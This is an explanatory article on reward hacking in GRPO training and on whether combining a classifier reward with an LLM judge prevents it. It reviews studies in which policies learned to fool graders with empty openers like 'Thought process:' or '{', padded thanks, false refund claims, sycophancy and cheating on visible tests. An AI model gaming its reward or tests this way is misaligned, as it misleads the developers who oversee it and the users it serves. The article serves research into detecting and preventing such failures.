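# Combining a classifier reward with an LLM judge in GRPO training: what it prevents and where it fails

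## GRPO, the two kinds of grader, and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the grading by comparing the final result with a known one or by running tests. Most other tasks, such as writing a courteous and useful reply to a complaint, have no exact checker, so developers use a second model as the grader. This can be a small classifier trained for the purpose, whose score is called a classifier reward, or a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, called an LLM judge. A hybrid reward is any reward computed from both graders' scores.

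Each grader makes mistakes, and the model in training, called the policy, drifts toward answers that earn a high score because of those mistakes. A hybrid reward is meant to limit this drift: if the two graders make different mistakes, a bad answer that one scores highly should get a low score from the other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), reports that DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the main reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1's training to prevent such drift, and used them only in the last stage, to reward helpfulness and safety.

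### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained that model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024. A step starts from a prompt. The policy writes several different answers to it, often eight, and these form the group. The grader gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $G$ answers in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. An answer with a reward above the group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, while answers below the average become less likely. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would take, according to the RLHF Book,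 Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

After division by the standard deviation, a rare success has a much larger advantage than a common one. Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. With four successes out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. An answer that earns 1 by tricking the grader gets the same advantage as one that earns it by solving the task.

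The division also erases the size of the difference. If seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.81, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, so a trivial difference in the grader's scores can produce a full-sized update when nothing else separates the answers. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, written δ in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero or nearly zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation, which removes a bias toward prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. The RLHF Book points out that this also gives less weight to hard prompts on which one answer happens to succeed, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

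GRPO then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, because it can't identify which sentence earned the score. If one flattering line raises the score of an otherwise ordinary answer, the update reinforces the whole answer. The line becomes distinguishable from the rest only over many groups, as it keeps appearing in the high-scoring answers.

The full objective, which each update tries to increase, adds two brakes:

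$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further once it is more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction set by the sign of the advantage, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy.

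The second brake, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, works over the whole run. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence grows without limit as the policy shifts toward text that the reference model would almost never write, so Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as an anchor against reward hacking through degenerate output. It protects less against an exploit that the reference model already writes often, because making that exploit more frequent adds little divergence. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, omits the penalty, but its reward comes from a rule-based checker, which is harder for a policy to fool than a learned grader.

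### What the graders read and what they return

A classifier processes the finished answer, usually together with the prompt, in a single pass. A small layer on top of the network converts its internal state into a number, without generating any text. Developers can train the classifier on labelled examples, so that the number is the probability of a label such as "polite" or "correct", or on pairs of answers where people preferred one, so that the number is a score with no fixed scale. Most of the literature calls the second type a reward model, but the term "classifier reward" covers both.

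An LLM judge takes in the same material plus written instructions and returns text. The RLHF Book reprints a judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, briefly explain its choice, and end with a fixed code for the winner that a program can extract. GRPO needs a number for every answer, so a judge prompt used in training has to ask for a score instead.

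The judge therefore needs more compute than the classifier. With 1,000 training prompts and groups of eight, one pass through the training set requires 8,000 gradings. If the judge writes a 200-token explanation each time, it generates 1.6 million tokens, while the classifier generates none. Each of those tokens requires another run through a network that is usually much larger than the classifier. But the judge is more flexible, because a developer can change the criterion by editing the instructions, whereas a classifier needs new labels and new training.

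The two kinds of grader also differ in repeatability. A classifier's parameters are fixed and it samples nothing, so the same input gets the same score, apart from rounding differences between machines. A judge that samples its words may change its verdict from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.563, below the usual standard of 0.8. On the simpler task of saying whether a summary contradicts its article, Qwen3-32B scored 0.788 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.326.

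Averages over many items are more stable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a GPT-4o mini judge ten times on 200 items per task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That stability is useful for comparing whole models but helps GRPO less, because GRPO compares eight individual answers. If all eight are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, dividing by the standard deviation turns that noise into full-sized advantages. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they slow learning.

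Many developers switch the sampling off. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, this lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen and from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy to 80.6% for Qwen and 61.4% for Llama, but took three times as much compute.

When people call a classifier a stable reward, they mean only that it gives the same answer the same score every time, not that the score is right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that two small LLM judges were consistent but often inaccurate. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed with one another almost perfectly.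 Both judges were also too generous, Llama by 23 points on average. This is a small study by one author, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to better judges or better answers. The distinction between consistency and accuracy still holds, and it applies even more strongly to a classifier, whose scores are repeatable by construction.

A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled texts. The policy changes during training and may soon write kinds of text that don't appear in that set, but the classifier will score them just as consistently as before. This consistency helps the policy learn exploits. A phrase that earns an undeserved 0.95 once will earn it again, so the error, unlike a random one, pushes the policy in the same direction in group after group.

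### Reward hacking as a gap between two scores

An exploit is a kind of output that a grader rewards even though it does not do what the designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to produce exploits. Developers cannot detect this from the reward curve, because the reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the grader. They need a reference grader that scores samples of the policy's output but does not contribute to the reward. It can be an exact checker, a stronger judge or a human. When both scores are on the same scale, the gap between them measures reward hacking. Typically, when hacking occurs, the reward keeps climbing while the reference score levels off or falls.

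Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the same pattern as over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and scores worse on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model scores better even on new prompts, but the score is a poor measure of the intended goal. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output.

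Reward hacking has occurred in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that praised almost anything users told it. It warmly encouraged one user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI withdrew the update on April 28. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of his course that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

A reference grader has flaws too. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and evaluated them with the second. Wang and colleagues recount that the two scores agreed early on and then diverged, with the first model scoring the policy too highly. Lambert puts the divergence at about 150,000 training samples. But both models had learned from the same kind of labeller, and an error common to those labellers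 would affect both scores without creating a gap. The measured gap is therefore better read as a minimum for how much the first model overrated the policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of reward overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label the data for smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, and the fall was milder with larger proxies and more data. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They used PPO and best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score), not GRPO, which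 did not yet exist.

A recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so by this formula it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. This study also used a single grader and did not use GRPO. If more labels improve robustness this slowly, it makes sense to ask what a different kind of grader would add.

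### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a model to answer customers' messages. The reward comes from a politeness classifier trained on old replies that staff had labelled as polite or rude. The polite replies often thanked the customer, so the classifier gives high scores to replies that contain thanks.

A customer writes that the company has charged her twice and asks for a refund. The policy writes eight replies. Seven are ordinary and score 0.80. The eighth thanks her four times and scores 0.96, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. After a few hundred such steps, the replies contain little but thanks, and the average reward is 0.98. The reference grader, a staff member who reads a sample of replies every week, finds that fewer and fewer customers get an answer.

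The company now adds an LLM judge, instructed to give 1 if the reply answers the customer's question and 0 if it does not. The reward becomes the average of the classifier's score and the judge's. A reply made of thanks gets 0.49 and a plain, helpful one gets 0.90, so the helpful reply ranks higher whenever both appear in the same group. But if none of the eight replies is helpful, the judge gives them all 0. Subtracting the group mean then cancels the judge's score, and the number of thanks again decides the ranking.

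A third kind of reply thanks the customer four times and tells her that her refund is on its way, though nobody has issued one. The judge is given only the text, and the text answers her question. This reply scores 0.99, higher than the honest one. The judge's usefulness to the company therefore depends on whether a bad reply must score well with both graders to earn a high reward, which is determined by how the company combines the scores, and on whether training ever produces bad replies that do.

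## Why a classifier that tests well fails as a reward

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held out from its training data, so its test accuracy is an average over that kind of text. Suppose that one in a thousand of the company's old replies is rude but contains a thank-you, and the politeness classifier labels 90% of these polite. These errors add less than 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, so it can still score 95% on the test. If a policy later writes such replies half the time, the same classifier is wrong on at least 45% of the policy's output.

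A classifier's scores can become less accurate as training changes the policy's answers. At the start, the answers resemble the texts that the classifier learned from, so the scores are about as accurate as they were on the test. Each update then makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or merely overrated. Answers that the classifier underrates become rarer, so they can't balance the overrated ones. After enough updates, the policy writes many answers unlike anything in the classifier's training data. No labels constrained the scores for such answers, so the errors can be large, and further updates favour the answers that those errors overrate.

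*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point statistically. A reward model fitted to answers from the initial policy gives an inconsistent estimate of the parameters that would suit a later policy, meaning that the estimate would not converge on the right values even with unlimited data from the initial policy.

The pattern also appears with larger and more recent policies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor, using a variant of GRPO and a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began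 with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second run, on story writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt.

A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot detect the repetition. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations of up to four replies, with the earlier replies included in the reward model's input. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

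### Random errors and errors in one direction

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. They conclude that the harm to training depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

The arithmetic for random errors is short. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of good answers that it rejects. A bad answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a good one earns $1-\rho^-$. The difference between them is

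$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the classifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, subtracting the group mean leaves the correct learning signal multiplied by $J$, which is one minus the false positive and false negative rates. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. The policy learns nothing when $J=0$ and moves in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative.

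Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But random errors don't always average out. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on just 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

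An error that depends on a feature of the answer is more dangerous than one that doesn't, because the policy can learn to add that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "python", the policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the opening word "Certainly" triggered the error, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

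A classifier's errors are of this second type, since its score is a fixed function of the text. Whether a policy exploits them depends on how often it writes the misscored text, and if it already does so often, very little training is enough. In the small GRPO runs reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the starting model's answers already exploited the grader. After 20 rounds and only 320 sampled answers, that share reached 97.8%. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

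Test accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier will hold up as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a model for scoring reasoning steps that withstood deliberate attacks, yet a policy still hacked it during training. They also cite a case that favours classifiers, in which a policy hacked a verifier that writes out its verdict but not one that only returns a score. Not all classifiers fail, so it makes sense to measure how fast a given one degrades.

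### Drift in the training of a theorem prover

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Its checks are exact but slow. In the paper's GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter prover, each step produced 1,024 proofs, and 64 parallel Lean processes took about 420 seconds to check them, about 40% of the step's total time.

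They therefore trained faster evaluators on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already labelled, and compared three:

- ModernBERT, a classifier with 395 million parameters.
- A "one-token" classifier with 8 billion parameters, which returns the probability that a proof is valid.
- A cascade, which passes the proofs that the one-token classifier accepts to a 4-billion-parameter model. This second model writes out the feedback that it expects from Lean, and the cascade accepts a proof only if both models do.

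ModernBERT correctly classified 58.6% of 68,932 proofs by other provers, the one-token classifier 83.1% (with a threshold tuned on separate data) and the cascade 87.8%.

During training, Lean and an evaluator graded the same proofs in parallel. When the evaluator finished, after about 90 seconds for the cascade, the system kept the verdicts Lean had reached and used the evaluator's predictions for the remaining proofs. Lean decided the reward for 40 to 44% of the proofs in the cascade and one-token runs. This hybrid therefore combines the evaluator with an exact checker rather than an LLM judge.

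The next table gives results on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the prover solved in one attempt, and pass@32 is the percentage it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The last three columns show the evaluator's false-positive rate on the proofs the policy wrote in that run. Lean checked these proofs afterwards.

| Reward source | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
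|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8 | 72.8 | – | – | – |
| Lean only, 60 s limit per proof | 62.4 | 71.3 | – | – | – |
| Lean only, 13 s limit per proof | 59.8 | 69.7 | – | – | – |
| Lean and cascade | 62.2 | 72.4 | 17.8 | 25.7 | 28.9 |
| Lean and one-token classifier | 57.6 | 70.3 | 37.0 | 56.9 | 74.1 |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4 | 63.1 | 87.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Cascade only | 59.0 | 70.7 | – | – | – |

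The one-token classifier is the clearest case of a grader that tests well and then fails as a reward. At step 25, its accuracy on the policy's proofs was 81.1%, close to its test result. Accuracy fell to 68.0% by step 125 and 59.6% by step 250, as the false-positive rate doubled from 37.0% to 74.1%. Lean, an exact checker, determined two fifths of the rewards. If it covered valid and invalid proofs equally, an invalid proof at step 250 had roughly a 44% chance of being accepted.

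The miniF2F scores come from about step 170, the end of one pass through the training problems. Milikic and colleagues give no benchmark score for step 250, so we don't know how much the later drift hurt the prover. At step 170, the policy trained with the one-token classifier still scored 3.8 points higher than the starting model, less than half the gain of the Lean-only run.

A false-positive rate can also rise without exploitation. As a prover improves, its remaining invalid proofs may contain subtler mistakes, which are harder for any evaluator to catch. This could account for part of the cascade's rise, but it is a poor explanation for ModernBERT, whose policy fell 5.4 points below its starting score while the classifier accepted nearly every invalid proof. Milikic and colleagues call the pattern in the two weaker evaluators "consistent with reward hacking". However, ModernBERT was a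 bad grader from early on, already accepting 87.6% of invalid proofs at step 25.

The cascade held up much better and saved 31% of the time per step. Requiring two models to agree may have helped, but the second model was also more accurate than the first, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also doesn't show how an LLM judge would have performed in Lean's place. A judge could check every proof, but it would accept some invalid ones.

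### A small scorer that improved long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report success with a much smaller classifier reward in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Their scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. It takes a reference answer and the policy's answer as input and predicts the rating of the policy's answer. The reference probably makes some exploits harder, because an answer on the wrong subject does not resemble it, but the method needs a reference for every training prompt.

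They used it in GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on explanations, instructions and other long-form writing. GPT-4, as the reference grader, gave at least 4 out of 5 to 70.7% of the 3B model's answers, up from 53.2% before training. The 7B model reached 59.1% without this training. Rewarding word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) lowered the 3B model's result to 40.7%, and rewarding similarity to the reference answer (BERTScore) lowered it to 47.9%.

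Four of the authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written them. By their ratings, the success rate rose from 37.8% to 51.0%. The 51.0% is odd because PrefBERT's rate is higher on each of the three datasets (55 to 60%), so the human ratings are better evidence that there was a gain than of its size.

In the same study, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, twenty times the size of PrefBERT, rewarded length. By step 60, the policy trained with it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Its answers averaged 710 words, against 258 for the PrefBERT policy. The human raters put this policy below the untrained model, with a success rate of 31.7%, but GPT-4 gave it 71.6%, slightly more than the PrefBERT policy. Adding an LLM judge to that reward model might therefore not have fixed the problem.

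Li and colleagues did not test how far a policy could exploit PrefBERT. They ran no attack on it and trained for a single pass through the data. The PrefBERT policy used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model. This may be a real improvement, since the raters often found the formatted answers more readable. But PrefBERT may also overrate formatting, and longer training may increase its use further.

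### Repairing the classifier

If a classifier fails because its training data contains nothing like the policy's new outputs, an obvious remedy is to add examples of them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in advance by training two models against each other. The "Hacker" is a language model rewarded for getting high scores from a fixed reward model and for evading the "Auditor". The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine from the reward model's internal activations.

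Some high-scoring Hacker answers are good, and the Auditor should not learn to reject them. The method therefore uses an answer as a negative example only if it scores higher than one that people preferred. The answer's activations must also differ from those of a rejected answer in an unusual direction, away from the direction that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the original score, $A$ is the Auditor's score, and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer scored 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one scored 0.21 keeps 4%.

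For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the plain reward model raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate after training was 36.4%. On programming tasks, the rate of cheating on the visible tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the Auditor and to 18.4% with it. The share of problems solved was slightly higher with the Auditor, at 38.4% compared with 37.1%.

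These are large reductions, but the Auditor is itself a classifier, and Beigi and colleagues froze it before the second stage. They argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate Hacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. Their runs support this only for the exploits they measured and the length of training they used. They also trained with PPO rather than GRPO, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it can miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. Auditors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length, but transfer to or from programming was weak, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62 for ranking genuine answers above exploits, where 0.5 is chance.

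Retraining the reward model itself on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, also helped, reducing sycophancy to 43.1% and test cheating to 32.3%. Baldo and colleagues tried a similar repair in their counselling task, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 examples. In each new pair, the worse answer showed an exploit from the earlier run. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on the new model hacked it again, mostly through different behaviours. The two results are compatible because Beigi and colleagues measured particular exploits, while a general benchmark also includes the effects of any exploits that replace them.

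A classifier that is retrained once is then fixed again, so some methods keep retraining it while the policy trains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* refits the reward model after every $k$ policy updates, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved on the baselines in summarisation and chat without new labels. But reweighting can't add information about kinds of answer that are missing from the labelled data.

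Fresh outputs can supply it if something labels them correctly. In *Cooper* (2025), a rule-based checker confirms the good examples and the system makes bad ones by altering answers, which suits mathematics better than customer service. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) derives new comparisons from the policy's own outputs without further human annotation, so it has no outside source to correct errors the policy and reward model already share. Milikic and colleagues had exact Lean verdicts for about 40% of their proofs and suggest using them to update the evaluator between training cycles, but have not tried it. On a task with no exact checker, the cheapest source of fresh labels is often an LLM judge, and a classifier retrained on the judge's verdicts will also learn the judge's mistakes.

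## Which flaws of a judge a policy learns to exploit

An LLM judge can make crude mistakes even when its prompt includes the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each of 30,000 questions, the judge was given the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and had to determine whether the two answers matched.

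During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When later tested on 5,000 new questions, it wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and nearly all the other responses were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The run used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with four responses per prompt. It also used a small KL penalty, but this did not prevent the collapse.

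Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them, Llama 3 70B 81%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude Sonnet 4 12%. These rates describe older models, which their developers have since replaced. On 500 ordinary responses, the same Qwen judge agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, so a developer who checked it only on ordinary responses would have had no reason to distrust it.

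Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt reduced the 72B judge's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

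They also retrained judges to reject empty openers. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on these examples and 160,000 ordinary graded ones. The resulting judges accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, though none of the ten appeared in the added examples. Agreement with human graders stayed high, at 0.90 and 0.87.

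The added examples account for only part of this improvement. The untrained 7B model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, while an earlier judge fine-tuned from it on only the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 1.1%. That judge also used a different prompt, so the training may not explain the whole drop. Zhao and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run against the retrained judges, so their results show resistance to a fixed list of strings, not to a policy that can search for new ones.

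### Predicting the first exploit

Knowing which bad answers a judge accepts does not tell a developer which of them a policy will learn to write. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a puzzling example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small judge regraded the answers that the checker rejected. In one run the judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and in another it was the same model after fine-tuning had made it a more accurate grader.

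The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, which was more accurate than the original model. After about 450 steps, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or with long strings of gibberish. Its reward jumped while GPT-4o, the reference grader, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy did not exploit the original model in this way, although in a separate test that model had accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, close to the fine-tuned judge's 30%.

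Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose an explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. A flaw that the policy never triggers therefore does no harm. They call the product of the two rates, scaled to one training step, the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the pattern's propensity (the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of it) and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. The exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for the pattern at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

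They tested this on 14 patterns. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues and included "{", gibberish, fake system messages and confident claims that the answer is correct. The fourteenth was the opener "Thought process:". To measure false-positive rates, they submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often each judge accepted it. They used the same string for every problem, except for gibberish, where they generated new random characters each time. To measure propensities, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy.

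The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns), so Lyu and colleagues deliberately made them more common. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the starting policy and rotated the percentages so that every pattern had each one once. This let them separate how often the policy wrote a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

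The 36 main GRPO runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so $N$ was 256. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a rule-based checker served as the reference grader. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither.

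The 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The 14 strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would let in by accident. Six further runs partly addressed both problems. Each had its own starting policy and only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher propensity or the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and the policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

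| Judge | Pattern | Share of the starting policy's answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced method confirms the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | "Correct", with an appeal to unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
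| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Correct", with an appeal to unnamed theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – |

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. Each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, which was within the margin of error that the researchers had recorded.

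Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. A developer can therefore rule out many patterns from a judge's false-positive rates alone, but also needs the propensities to tell which of the remaining patterns the policy will exploit first.

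### Why the more accurate judge did worse

Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both of the judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original model on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The study's main runs showed no exploitation at exposures below 1.92, and the run in which a policy exploited the original judge was the only one where a pattern's exposure to that judge exceeded this value.

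A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, like a classifier's test accuracy, barely reflects such errors. Fine-tuning can make a judge better at recognising that 45° equals π/4 but worse at rejecting an answer with no content. Huang and colleagues saw only a small difference between the two judges on empty symbols because they averaged over several strings. The false-positive rate for a single string can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points, so a developer should test the exact strings that the policy writes.

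No policy exploited xVerify-0.5B, the most accurate of the four main judges at 98.5%. It accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 0.4% of problems. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy for 550 steps with a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify as the judge, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score throughout. xVerify returns a verdict without writing any reasoning, which makes it more like a classifier than like the other judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that this helps because there is no written reasoning for an answer to mislead. But xVerify was also trained specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the comparison does not show which of the two matters more.

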